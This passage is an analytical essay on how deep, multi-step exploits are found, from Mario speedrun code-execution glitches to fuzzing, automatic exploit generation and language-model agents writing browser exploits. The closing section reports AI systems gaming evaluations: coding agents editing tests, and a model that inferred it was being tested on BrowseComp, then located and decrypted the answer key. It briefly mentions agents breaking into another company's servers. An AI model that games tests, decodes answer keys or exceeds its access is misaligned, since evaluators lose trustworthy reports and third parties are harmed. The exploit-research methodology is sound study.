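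To get around this, Mario grabs a coin just after Yoshi's tongue has caught it. The game still treats the tongue as holding something. If a Chuck appears at that moment, it takes the coin's place, and Yoshi swallows the Chuck.

The game then looks for the instructions for eating a Chuck. The designers never wrote any, so the processor jumps to a meaningless address with no memory behind it. Reading from such an address returns the last number that passed along the console's internal wiring, and the processor carries out that number as an instruction. Doing so can put a new number on the wires, which becomes the next instruction. The sequence runs as follows:

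1. The first number is 1. As an instruction, it reads a byte from an address that depends on Yoshi's position. If Yoshi is in the right part of the level, the byte is 23.
2. The instruction 23 reads from an address that the player's button presses determine. With the right buttons, the result is 6.
3. The instruction 6 doubles a number in memory, dropping any overflow, and leaves the result on the wires. The number was 255, so the result is 254. Two harmless instructions later, the processor is back at the number 1.
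4. On the second pass, doubling gives 252, which makes the processor jump to another address with no memory. It runs harmless instructions there until an interrupt, a signal that diverts the processor to another task, sends it back to 1 again.
5. On the third pass, doubling gives 248. This instruction leaves the wires unchanged, so the processor repeats it at one address after another until it reaches an address that is only partly disconnected. The number there comes out as 251, which switches the processor into a mode where interrupts no longer divert it.

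The processor then runs through a few hundred meaningless instructions until it reaches the controller data, where it starts running the player's button presses as code. Without the switch at the end of step 5, it would probably have hit an instruction that sent it back before it reached that data. Doomsday31415 and colleagues write that the number 251 appears "by what can only be described as a miracle".

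The player has to get at least seven things right: taking the coin, having the Chuck appear at that moment, placing Yoshi correctly, holding the right buttons, and entering three correct frames of input at the end. The player gains nothing from any of the first six. If the coin or the Chuck goes wrong, the game carries on as usual, but a mistake after Yoshi swallows the Chuck would probably freeze or crash the game.

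The last three frames contain 21 bytes that matter. Random button presses would produce exactly those bytes about once in 4 × 10<sup>50</sup> attempts. Other sequences also work, including a five-frame version from an earlier run, but random presses would have almost no chance of producing any of them.

Not every step required insight, however. Doomsday31415 and colleagues don't explain how Masterjun found the buttons that steer the processor in step 2, but those buttons fill only two bytes. That gives 65,536 possibilities, few enough for a program to try each one from a saved state. For the final three frames, though, someone had to know which bytes of memory start the credits, then write a program that changes those bytes and fits into eight bytes of button presses per frame. The team shortened this program from five frames to three by calling the game's own routine for starting the credits.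 They also wrote two-frame versions, which worked in an emulator but failed on a real console.

Once people understood the trick, they could do a version of it by hand. freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015) features a player who finished the game in six minutes by having Yoshi eat a Chuck. The player used turtle shells to set object positions, which served as the instructions, as they did in Masterjun's 2014 run. Another player soon finished in under two minutes.

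### An accidental crash in The Lost Levels

Someone accidentally found the crucial bug in The Lost Levels, the Japanese sequel to Super Mario Bros. According to GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game*, a casual player calling themselves Luigi's Sidekick posted clips on 13 March 2025, including one in which the game crashed in the final level and the Nintendo Switch returned to its menu.

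Speedrunners didn't notice the clip for about two weeks. On 28 March, Simplistic6502, who makes tool-assisted runs, came across it and worked out why the game had crashed. Four days later, on 1 April, alexyweb and colleagues submitted a complete run that used the bug.

The game has six slots for enemies and other objects. A long firebar, a rotating chain of fireballs, needs two slots. To find the second, the game searches the slots in order until it finds a zero. If every slot is full, it keeps searching past the end of the list. The first time this happens, the firebar fills an unused byte and does no harm. The second time, the game reaches its list of enemy types, where zero stands for a green Koopa, a kind of turtle. It treats the Koopa as free space and replaces it with enemy number 132, which doesn't exist.

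When the game looks up what enemy 132 should do, it reads past the end of another table and jumps to a timer in memory. Three bytes further on are the button presses of both players. Threecreepio, another member of the team, used this to reach the ending:

1. Player two holds B and Select, which spells the return instruction 96 and keeps the game from crashing.
2. Mario takes damage. This changes the timer in a way that brings the processor to the first player's buttons.
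3. The two players' buttons now spell an instruction to jump to whatever address two other bytes contain.
4. Those bytes hold the horizontal positions of two fireballs that Mario has thrown. With the fireballs at 129 and 170, they give the address of the routine that runs when Mario reaches the axe at the end of the game.

The accident produced only the crash, which was an annoyance for anyone trying to finish the game. Players may have triggered it before and restarted without thinking about it. Even someone who could cause it every time would have been unlikely to find the rest of the exploit by playing. If the fireballs' positions were random, both would be right only once in 65,536 attempts, and the player would also have to be pressing the right buttons. Only people who knew what such a crash might mean, and who could trace it through the program, could see it as the first step of something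 useful.

The finished exploit rewarded speedrunners with a faster time. HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026) later made it nine frames faster in *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.668*, which put it 19.25 seconds ahead of the fastest run without code execution. HappyLee was new to the technique and spent most of the project learning how it worked.

### A year's work on the original game

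The original Super Mario Bros. contains the same bug, but alexyweb and colleagues wrote that none of its levels had the right arrangement of enemies to create an enemy that doesn't exist. Threecreepio decided to check anyway, and recalls in an account on TASVideos being "confident that it was of course not possible".

Threecreepio chose the version for the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese add-on that loads games from disks. One instruction that was likely to come up would have trapped the cartridge version in an endless loop, but not the disk version. The disk version also has an unusual "minus world", a set of glitched levels that players can reach through a bug. The game fills the first of these levels by reading parts of its own program as a list of enemies. The list includes many copies of Bowser, the game's main villain, and each copy takes up two slots, as a long firebar does.

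From April to October 2025, Threecreepio repeatedly tried every combination of enemies that the level would produce, gave up, and came back. One slot was always left empty, and a single Goomba, a mushroom-like enemy, would have filled it if it had walked right instead of left. While discussing this with the speedrunner Kosmic, Threecreepio remembered that beetles replace Goombas once a player has finished the game. A beetle turns to face the player when it lands, so the player can make it walk to Bowser.

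This level had no Koopa in a suitable place for the game to overwrite. Instead, the second Bowser changed the number that records whether the player is standing, jumping or climbing. Its new value, 132, sent the processor to the graphics chip's registers, where what it reads depends on tiny differences in timing. -7 had already described a different bug that led to the same address and called it the best known lead, but nobody had made it work.

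The team made progress because OnehundredthCoin, who was writing an emulator, had recently studied what the processor reads from that chip. OnehundredthCoin heard about the problem by chance on one of Kosmic's livestreams. In this situation, the processor could read the height of a nearby squid three times in a row, so a player could choose one instruction by moving the squid up or down. Starting from a copy of the game's memory, OnehundredthCoin tested all 256 possible values and found about 20 that wrote to potentially useful places. Some of them changed the game itself, which was possible because a disk game runs from memory that a program can overwrite.

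Threecreepio compared each option with a listing of the game's program. One broke the routine that scrolls the screen and brought the processor to within 20 bytes of some stored button presses, but the processor could not get past those 20 bytes. Simplistic6502 then suggested playing as Luigi, which moved some of the possible changes along by one byte. One of the new options altered the routine that handles power-ups. After a mushroom rises out of its block, the altered routine sends the processor to a point 22 bytes before another copy of the button presses. The team could control the bytes in between well enough for the processor to reach that copy. Within 15 minutes of testing this option, Threecreepio could run code.

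The finished run has seven main stages.

| What the player does | What it achieves |
|---|---|
| Finish the minus world | Beetles replace Goombas |
| Start again as Luigi and return to the minus world | Moves a later change to the program by one byte |
| Lead a beetle to the Bowsers | Fills the last slot, so that the second overflow sends the processor to the graphics chip |
| Have the squid at the right height | Selects the instruction that alters the power-up routine |
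| Reset the console, go to level 3-1 and arrange the enemies, the screen and Mario | Makes the bytes before the button presses safe to run |
| Let a mushroom rise from a block | Sends the processor towards the button presses |
| Enter 12 frames of button presses | Starts the ending |

In the first stage, the player finishes the game normally and unlocks a harder version of it. The next five stages bring no advantage unless the player also completes the seventh. Even when completed, the exploit is slower than playing normally, Kotaku reported. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* quotes Kosmic as saying the work was mainly about "the achievement of making it possible and solving it".

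The exploit doesn't work reliably on real hardware. The processor and the graphics chip can start in any of four alignments when the console powers on, and at least one gives the wrong instruction. Other timing also varies from console to console, and some older graphics chips don't allow the necessary read. The team got the run to work on a real console at least three times.

This method doesn't work on the cartridge version. An earlier run, also on TASVideos, achieved code execution on that version, but only by swapping cartridges while the console was on. The player used Super Mario Bros. 3 to write a program into memory and the game Tennis to set the starting world.

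### How much was luck

Luck played a part in both discoveries. A casual player crashed The Lost Levels by accident. In the original game, Bowser happened to overwrite two unused bytes at once, so the team didn't need a third overflow, which the level couldn't provide. OnehundredthCoin had already studied the graphics chip for another reason. But this luck was useful only to people who understood the program well enough to recognize it.

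That understanding also gave the team a kind of intermediate reward. No score went up when the processor first jumped to the graphics chip, but they knew that leaving the game's own program was a large part of the problem, so they kept that result and built on it. Novelty search and Go-Explore also keep unrewarded results, but someone has to specify which differences matter. The speedrunners could revise their idea of progress as they learned more. A simple measure of how close the processor came to the button presses would have misled them, because the route that failed came within 20 bytes and the route that worked started 22 bytes away.

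They also searched exhaustively when they could. Testing every possible value of one byte takes no insight, but it was practical only because earlier reasoning had reduced the problem to a single byte. They also knew from the bug in The Lost Levels which routine to examine. Without that knowledge, they would have had to search the whole game, where speedrunners had found many bugs over several decades but none that allowed code execution without outside help.

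This fits the weak form of the claim. The team needed four days when they had a crash to start from and an obvious path to the controller data, but about a year when more steps were missing and they had no accident to help them. That year was needed despite a complete listing of the program, saved states and experience with similar exploits. The two games aren't a controlled comparison, though, because the team worked on the original intermittently. We also don't know how many other games people have studied without finding anything.

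The experts' conclusion that the exploit was impossible was also too broad. alexyweb and colleagues may well have been right that no level in the original game can create a nonexistent enemy, but that ruled out only one route. The final exploit uses the same bug without needing a nonexistent enemy.

### An automatic player with a short lookahead

Tom Murphy's program PlayFun plays NES games by searching possible button presses in an emulator. Murphy (2013) presented it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* at SIGBOVIK, a joke conference, but the program is real. It found several small exploits but nothing like code execution.

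PlayFun first learns a goal from a short recording of a person playing, with no other information about the game. It looks for lists of memory locations whose values tend to rise during play. To compare two moments, it finds the first location on the list where they differ and counts the moment with the higher value as better. If the world number comes first and the level number second, level 2-1 beats level 1-4. PlayFun collects many such lists and gives more weight to those that rise the most between the start and end of the recording.

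PlayFun considers about 40 ways to spend the next ten frames, a sixth of a second. It follows each one with 40 longer sequences of button presses, which last from about one to 13 seconds, and chooses the ten frames that lead to the best results. It keeps good sequences for the next round and replaces bad ones with random sequences or altered copies of the best. From time to time, it goes back several hundred frames and tries to improve what it did. Producing 16 seconds of play took about an hour on a fast desktop computer.

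Murphy's first version tried all 256 button combinations for a single frame and kept the best, and Mario twitched in place. The full version, which looks further ahead, clears the first level every time. It also found that Mario can stomp on a Goomba from below, because the game counts any contact as a stomp if he is moving downwards. In one case, Mario bounced off one Goomba into the feet of another just after the top of his jump, and the second bounce carried him to a platform he couldn't otherwise have reached. That exploit takes precise timing, but the benefit comes almost immediately, well within PlayFun's lookahead.

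PlayFun's other tricks were even shallower. In Bubble Bobble, it paused the game for about a thousand frames when its character was in danger, discarding sets of possible futures until it found a good one. In Tetris, it stacked the blocks badly, then paused just before losing and never resumed. Pausing takes one button press, and Murphy suspects that pausing looked like modest progress because counters such as the position in the music kept rising.

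Murphy's biggest difficulty was a dead-end ledge with coins on it in the second level of Super Mario Bros. Mario would jump up for the coins and stay there until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computing time on this problem, and added a step that went back and revised earlier moves, but that didn't solve it. The cause turned out to be a mistake in how the program weighted its goals. Correcting this measure of progress, rather than searching more, got Mario to take the coins and jump back down.

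PlayFun's goals came from the game's memory instead of its displayed score, so corrupting memory could have counted as progress. One of the lists Murphy prints includes the byte that the 2026 run of Super Mario Bros. raises from 1 to 2 to start the ending. But the exploit changes that byte only at its last stage, after minutes of preparation, and PlayFun looked no more than 13 seconds ahead. It built most of its button presses from pieces of one person's ordinary play, which would rarely include the combinations such exploits need. PlayFun also played the cartridge version, where this exploit doesn't work.

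### No automatic discovery so far

No published work seems to report an automatic system finding arbitrary code execution in a console game without human help. A few projects have come close to looking for it. Lewis's *nesfuzz* is a fuzzer for NES games, a program that tries many altered inputs in search of unusual behaviour. It starts from a recorded speedrun, changes the button presses and looks for memory states that haven't occurred before. Its documentation doesn't mention code execution.

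In *Mass glitch hunting through Regex searches?*, Jigwally searched the programs of many NES games for patterns of instructions that might contain a bug. The ideal find was a game that used the controller's direction buttons to choose where the processor jumped. Many results were false alarms, and Jigwally wasn't sure that any NES game had such a bug. The software-testing company Antithesis used to have new engineers make its automatic tester beat NES games, reasoning that victory screens and bugs are both hard to find. The aim was to reach the victory screen, not to run code.

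The fact that no automatic system has found such an exploit is weak evidence that none can. Few people have tried, and ordinary game scores don't reward looking for one. For a system trained to score points, a crash usually only ends the attempt. The same kinds of programming mistake cause glitches in games and bugs in other software, as *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024) notes, but software engineers have paid little attention to the glitches that speedrunners use.

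A fairer test of automatic search would reward intermediate steps toward code execution. An emulator can detect when the processor starts running data, such as a timer or an enemy's position, as code. A search that saved every state where this happened would have an intermediate point to build on, roughly where speedrunners found theirs. If that search still failed in games where code execution is known to be possible, the failure would be much stronger evidence of the limits of automatic search than the current lack of reported results.

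## Finding software crashes and turning them into working exploits

The team that broke The Lost Levels started from a crash and then worked out how to make the console do something useful after it. Security researchers do the same with ordinary software. They look for an input that makes a program misbehave, then try to use the misbehaviour to control the program. Automatic tools have been good at the first step for more than a decade, but human experts did most of the second until 2026. Researchers have counted successes at both steps, often on the same programs, so software is one of the better places to test how much depth matters.

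### A picture grown from one word

The simplest fuzzers alter a program's input at random and check only whether the program crashes. Michal Zalewski's afl-fuzz also records which parts of the program's code each input reaches. If an input takes a new path, the fuzzer saves that input and alters it to make later ones.

*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (Zalewski, 2014) describes running this fuzzer on a program that reads JPEG images. Fuzzers normally start from a valid sample file, but Zalewski supplied a text file containing only the word "hello". The program rejected it immediately, because a JPEG must begin with two particular bytes.

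Within about a millisecond, the fuzzer tried the right first byte. The program still rejected the file, but it took a slightly different path through its code, so the fuzzer saved the new version. Working from that version, it soon found the second byte, and the program began to treat the file as a damaged JPEG. The fuzzer then produced the tables and markers that make up the rest of the format. After about six hours on an eight-core computer, it had a valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

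This took several hundred million runs of the program, at roughly ten thousand a second. Blind guessing would need far more. Even if just 20 bytes had to have exact values, a random file would match them all only about once in 10<sup>48</sup> attempts.

The intermediate reward was for running new code. It wasn't designed for JPEGs, and the fuzzer had no information about image formats. The reward helped because programs that read files typically check one part of the file before moving on to the code for the next, so each correct part unlocks code that hasn't run before. Zalewski reports that the fuzzer also produces GIFs when run on a GIF library, and valid scripts when run on the command interpreter bash. Gutmann (2016) started the same fuzzer from a file of cryptographic keys and later found that it had turned the file into a valid one in a completely different key format, although the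 contents were meaningless.

The method resembles novelty search, with a description of behaviour that happens to suit the task. A program has a limited number of branches, so the fuzzer can't collect meaningless novelties forever, as the Pokémon agent did with its animated flowers. The fuzzer also keeps old finds when it makes new ones. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the documentation for a successor to Zalewski's tool, contrasts this approach with greedier genetic algorithms and notes that keeping old finds lets the fuzzer explore features of a file format that could never occur together in one file.

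Although the image itself is not an exploit, a fuzzer that can build a valid one can also reach the rarely used code that processes it, where mistakes are more likely to have gone unnoticed.

### A comparison with no partial credit

Zalewski also described a check that would stop the fuzzer, in which a program compares part of its input with a 14-character password in a single operation. As with the combination lock, an input with 13 correct characters gets no further than one with none, so the fuzzer would have to guess the whole password from about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> possibilities. He therefore expected the fuzzer to have less success generating PNG images or complicated web pages from scratch.

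Symbolic execution gets past such a check by calculating the input instead of guessing it. The tool runs the program with a symbol in place of the input and records the conditions the symbol must meet for the program to take each branch. A constraint solver then finds an input that meets the conditions for the chosen branch.

Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016) combined the two methods in *Driller*. The slides for their talk use two toy programs to show why. One program accepts any whole number between 10 and 100, and random guessing succeeds on the sixth try. The other accepts only a number whose square is exactly 152,399,025. A fuzzer could guess for a very long time, but a solver given the conditions *x* > 10 and *x*² = 152,399,025 can return 12,345 at once.

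A weakness of symbolic execution is that each new branch can double the number of paths through a program (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, *Automatic Exploit Generation*, 2014), so thirty branches can mean more than a billion paths. Driller avoids most of this by leaving the exploration to an ordinary fuzzer, Zalewski's AFL. It calls the solver only when the fuzzer stops finding new code. The solver looks for inputs that pass the checks where the fuzzer got stuck, and the fuzzer then carries on from those inputs.

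Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automatic security tools run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each method had up to 24 hours per program. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 programs, fuzzing alone crashed 68, and Driller crashed 77, including six that neither of the other methods crashed.

The fuzzer got stuck on 41 programs. The solver produced new inputs for only 13 of them, and nine of the 13 then crashed. In those 13 programs, the fuzzer alone had found 28 percent of the code transitions that Driller eventually covered. The solver's inputs added another 15 percent, and further fuzzing from those inputs added the remaining 57 percent. A few exact values from the solver opened up large areas of code that random search could then explore with little computation.

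One program, which models electrical circuits, has several of these checks in sequence. The fuzzer got stuck almost immediately at a check for a particular four-byte number. Driller had to call the solver three times, each time to pass exact checks that led to more code, and reached a crash after about two and a quarter hours. If the program had required three exact four-byte numbers before showing any difference in behaviour, blind guessing would have needed about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> attempts. If each number led to new code, a fuzzer would need around 13 billion attempts in total, even if it always altered the right four bytes.

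This is close to the comparison needed to test the weak form of the claim, since the fuzzer was the same with and without the solver, but Driller also had 64 extra processor cores for solving, shared among all the programs. With more cores, the fuzzer alone might have passed some of the easier checks, but each exact four-byte value would still have taken billions of guesses. In the mailing-list thread *'Driller' tool uses AFL* (Eißfeldt, 2016), Zalewski called the approach viable and thought the contest programs were probably a legitimate benchmark, though not the one he would have chosen.

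Most of the crashes anyone found in this contest needed no solver. Fuzzing alone crashed more than half of the programs, and the solver added nine more, a modest gain.

### Programming a machine that nobody designed

A crash shows that an input pushed a program into a state its author hadn't planned for. Usually the program stops, which is of little use to an attacker who wants to read a secret or run their own code. Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, describes the work of turning a crash into an exploit as a kind of programming.

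In Dullien's account, a programmer has in mind an intended machine with certain states and rules for moving between them. The finished program imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer, which can be in far more states. A "weird state" is one that matches no state of the intended machine and isn't a temporary step between two of them. When a bug puts the computer in a weird state, the program keeps applying its ordinary operations to data that no longer make sense. Each new input triggers some of those operations, so the inputs act as instructions for an accidental computer, which Dullien calls a weird machine.

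Exploitation has three parts. The attacker brings the program into a suitable normal state, triggers the bug, and sends inputs that make the weird machine break one of the intended machine's security rules. The exploit in The Lost Levels had the same three parts.

A weird machine is hard to program because its instructions are side effects of code written for another purpose. An attacker has to discover what each instruction does, and many are awkward to use. It is also hard to know in advance which states an attacker can reach. Dullien lists several famous bugs that much of the profession considered harmless until someone exploited them.

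In Dullien's small example, a server stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a password, and gives a secret to anyone who sends the right password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who sends *n* messages should have at most an *n* / 2<sup>32</sup> chance of getting someone else's secret. Unrealistically, the attacker can also pause the server once, at any moment, and flip a single bit in almost any part of its memory.

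Dullien wrote two versions of this server that behave identically in normal use. One keeps the secrets in linked lists, where each entry records the location of the next. Dullien gives a ten-action attack on this version: seven messages to arrange the memory, the bit flip, and two more messages. Only the last action returns the stolen secret. The other version keeps the secrets in a plain table. Dullien proves that anything an attacker can achieve against it by flipping a bit, an attacker who can't flip bits could achieve with at most 10,000 extra messages. Sending that many would raise the chance of success by about two in a million.

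No search, however strong, would therefore find a worthwhile exploit against the table. So when a tool can't turn a crash into an exploit, its search may be too weak, or there may be nothing to find. We can tell which by giving the same crash to a better searcher.

### Solving for the whole exploit

The first system to do both jobs automatically was a planner. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, expressed the problem as a search for an input *x* such that

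bug(*x*) ∧ exploit(*x*) = true.

The first condition is that the input makes the program do something unsafe with its memory. The second is that the program then runs the attacker's instructions. The AEG system uses symbolic execution to look for an unsafe operation in the source code. When it finds one, it runs the compiled program to see how the memory is laid out, then uses a solver to search for an input that meets both conditions. Finally, it tries the input on the real program to check that it works.

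Because the solver handles all the conditions together, it doesn't matter that there is no reward for satisfying only half of them. The hard part is the number of paths. AEG reduces it by considering only inputs likely to cause trouble, such as those long enough to overflow the program's storage. It also prioritizes paths on which it has already found a harmless mistake, on the theory that a programmer who made one error may have made a worse one further along. Finding a harmless mistake therefore acts as a kind of intermediate reward, which the researchers based on their knowledge of programmers.

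AEG produced 16 working exploits for 14 open-source programs. Generating an exploit took just under two minutes on average and 21 minutes at most. Two of the exploits used previously unreported bugs. AEG needed no hints for ten of the exploits. For five, a person had to specify what part of the input should look like, and for one, a person supplied an almost complete input. An existing symbolic-execution tool without the new restrictions found only one of the bugs.

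For AEG, finding the right path through a program was often harder than finding the input bytes for an exploit. Once it had found the path, there were often many working exploits. When Avgerinos and colleagues let it keep generating variants for an hour on each of five programs, it produced between 576 and 3,265 different exploits per program from the same set of conditions.

These results don't give a success rate, since the researchers took the programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities. AEG also needed the source code and handled only two common types of bug. The researchers left integer overflows and overflows in the heap, the part of memory that a program allocates as it runs, for later work. Most importantly, Avgerinos and colleagues didn't try to defeat standard defences such as placing a program's memory at unpredictable addresses. In *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation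 for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, Heelan recalls developing a similar solver-based method in 2009. It worked on targets with few protections, but Heelan concluded that it was too limited to be a reasonable way to produce exploits for real-world software.

To use a solver, someone has to describe the finished exploit in terms of the program's memory. This is feasible when corrupting one value is enough to take control. Against modern defences, an attacker may first need a way to read memory, then a way to change it, and then a way to use both to get the desired effect. Each stage depends on what the previous one made possible, so it is hard to state all the conditions in advance.

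### Language models start from the bug

Language models can work on such stages one after another. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) built agents on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and gave them a bug in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. An earlier agent built on Opus 4.5 had found the bug, which was previously unknown, so the models couldn't have seen an exploit for it in training.

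Heelan set six scenarios with different defences and goals. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes. A full-length run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. Together, the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in less than an hour.

In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write specified text to a file. Heelan had switched on many defences and removed every feature of QuickJS that could access the file system. The agent solved it in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens, by chaining seven function calls. That run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel and puts the true cost nearer $150.

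None of the seven calls would have counted as success alone, but the agents had some signal to guide their search. In every successful approach, they first turned the bug into a general way to read and change the program's memory. They worked out how to do this by reading the source code, using debugging tools and trying things. They could check that it worked long before they had a finished exploit, much as the speedrunners could tell that the processor had left the game's own program. The agents got no points for this step, but they could recognise it as progress because of what the models had learned in training.

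Prior knowledge probably mattered a great deal. Heelan stresses that the exploits combined weaknesses human specialists already know into new sequences, and didn't break any defence in a new way. He had never seen the approach GPT-5.2 took in the hardest scenario and couldn't find it written down, but thought some professionals might know it. He published the code and the raw data, and heise online's *AI and Security* praised the study for documenting exactly what he did. Others could therefore repeat the experiment without the source code or the debugger to see which kinds of help the agents needed.

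According to Heelan, computing power alone can produce exploits only if the agent can search without human help and has a fast, accurate way to check its solution. Exploit writing meets both conditions, because the agent can practise on a copy of the target and an exploit either produces the forbidden effect or doesn't. When an agent breaks into a live network, one wrong move may alert the defenders and end the attempt. Heelan thinks his results are weaker evidence about this kind of task, which the UK AI Security Institute tests on a simulated network.

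QuickJS is also at least ten times less complex than the JavaScript engines in major browsers, and results soon differed on a harder target. In March 2026, Anthropic described how Opus 4.6, the successor to one of Heelan's models, had searched Firefox for bugs. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reports Claude Opus 4.6 Discovered 22 New Vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026) says that the model scanned more than 6,000 source files and that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, received 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 new vulnerabilities.

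Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for the bugs it had found. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in total, produced two working exploits. Both worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's protections, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 helped uncover 22 Firefox vulnerabilities*. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, but thought the gap was unlikely to "last very long", as quoted by MEXC.

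### The same bugs, one model later

The gap narrowed within about a month. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported a repeat of the Firefox experiment with a new Anthropic model. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, and in 29 further attempts it gained partial control of the processor without completing the exploit.

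*Firefox 147*, an online rendering of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, reports that researchers gave each model 50 groups of crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each, or 250 in all. The 181 full successes are therefore 72.4 percent of the attempts. The models worked from the same bugs, so most of Opus 4.6's failures can't be due to there being no exploit to find.

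Several of the 181 successes may have relied on the same bug, so they can't be counted as 181 different exploits. When the researchers removed the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview still had some success in 85.2 percent of attempts, but that figure includes partial successes and doesn't show how many of the full exploits depended on those two bugs. The test also covered only the JavaScript engine, and taking over a whole browser requires more. Carlini and colleagues describe one case in which the model took over a browser by linking four vulnerabilities.

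To see whether finding and exploiting improved at different rates, we need measures of both for the same two models. The table also includes scores from *Section 3* of the same rendering for CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. The last two rows come from Carlini and colleagues, who ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause on a scale from 1 to 5.

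| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Score for reproducing known bugs, 1,507 tasks | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Firefox attempts with at least partial success | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Firefox attempts with a full exploit | 0.8% | 72.4% |
| Crashes at levels 1 and 2, open-source projects | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete control (level 5), open-source projects | 0 | 10 |

On these measures, exploiting crashes improved much faster than finding them. The number of basic crashes slightly more than doubled, while complete takeovers rose from zero to ten and full Firefox exploits from two to 181.

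Some of that difference would appear even if the model had improved equally at everything, because small gains at each step of a long task multiply. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. A success rate of 0.8 percent then implies a 62 percent chance per step. Between the two models, failures at reproducing known bugs fell by about half, from 33 to 17 percent. If the failure rate at each step of an exploit had also halved, the success rate would have risen from 0.8 to about 12 percent. It would have risen to about 16 percent if an exploit took five steps, and to about 10 percent if it took 20.

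The actual figure was 72.4 percent, so multiplication can't explain the whole jump under these assumptions. But real steps aren't equally hard or independent. A model that lacks one necessary skill will fail nearly every time, however reliable it is otherwise, and will improve abruptly once it acquires that skill. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and they attribute the change to better coding, reasoning and autonomy. They don't report which stage Opus 4.6 had been failing at.

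Depth still made a large difference for the newer model. In the open-source test, Mythos Preview started from entry points rather than known bugs and caused about 60 basic crashes for every complete takeover. In the Firefox test, it started from a crash and completed the exploit in most attempts. The targets differed, and many of the open-source crashes may not have been exploitable, so we can't use the comparison to measure precisely how much effort the first stage takes. But the results fit the weak form, with the supplied crash as a stepping stone.

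The newer model's success at finding bugs also took many attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran it about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for a little under $20,000. The run that found the most serious bug cost less than $50, but they note that nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. They also ran the model several hundred times on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for about $10,000, and it found vulnerabilities including one that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. A fuzzer learns about a program only by running it, while a language model can also read the code, guess where a mistake might be, and run the program to test that guess.

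Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which was describing its own product. In April, outsiders couldn't check most of the newly found bugs because the software's developers hadn't yet fixed them. Researchers have since built two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic worked with them to run Mythos Preview on both, and reports that the model outperformed every other model they evaluated. In April, though, Mythos Preview found a memory bug in one virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers' systems apart on a shared computer, but could not turn the bug into a working exploit.

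## Language-model agents that took many steps to reach a scorer or an answer key

People asked the language models in the previous section to write exploits. Models also find exploits that nobody asked for, and most of these are short. A coding agent that can edit its own tests can cheat by changing a test so that a faulty program passes. If it can only read the tests, it can add special cases to the program that return the expected outputs. Either exploit has a depth of one, and when the score counts how many tests pass, each special case raises the score on its own.

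Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort reward hacks into four levels and put test rewriting at the highest. They expect models to start with simpler tricks, such as long or flattering answers, and to reach the highest level as training optimizes the reward more strongly. But they define the levels by what a model interferes with, not by how many steps it takes. For example, an agent with permission to edit a test file needs no more steps to rewrite a test than to flatter a judge.

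The best-known cases don't show how often coding agents do this. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, treat reports of advanced models exploiting visible tests as examples from particular tasks, not as estimates of prevalence. For a technical report in August 2026, OpenAI searched the reasoning its models wrote during past training and test runs. The vast majority of the cheating it found was looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. If the weak form of the claim is true, we would expect mostly shallow exploits like these, but they may also be the easiest kind for reviewers to recognize.

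Agents went much further in two cases from 2026. An Anthropic model worked out which test it was taking and decoded the answers, and hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into another company's servers.

### Identifying a test to find its answers

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. Anthropic used it to test Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the model began one question with an ordinary web search and then inferred that the question might be part of a test.

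The model went through a list of known benchmarks and ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. It then directed other agents, called sub-agents, to search for the right benchmark. They led it to BrowseComp and its encrypted answer file. Public code contained everything needed to decrypt the file. When the model's web tool couldn't handle the file, the model found another copy and decoded all 1,266 answers.

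The exploit had a depth of about five. The model had to suspect it was being tested, identify the test, find the answers, get a copy it could open, and decode them. If it had stopped after any of the first four steps, it would have been no closer to an answer. But it could check its progress at almost every stage. For example, it could check whether a question appeared in a benchmark and whether a decoded answer looked like an answer. As with the language models that wrote exploits for QuickJS, the score didn't reward these results, but the model could recognize them as progress.

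In its earlier training, the model probably learned what the benchmarks were called, that researchers often publish the answers, and how to write code to decode them. During the run, it connected this knowledge to the question it was working on by reasoning. Reinforcement learning may have made it persistent enough to check 122 questions to find one answer. A single run isn't enough to tell how much each of these mattered. Anthropic could learn more from a new test, created after the model's training data ended, with questions in the same style and answers protected in the same way. The model couldn't recall the test's name, so it would have to discover that the test existed.

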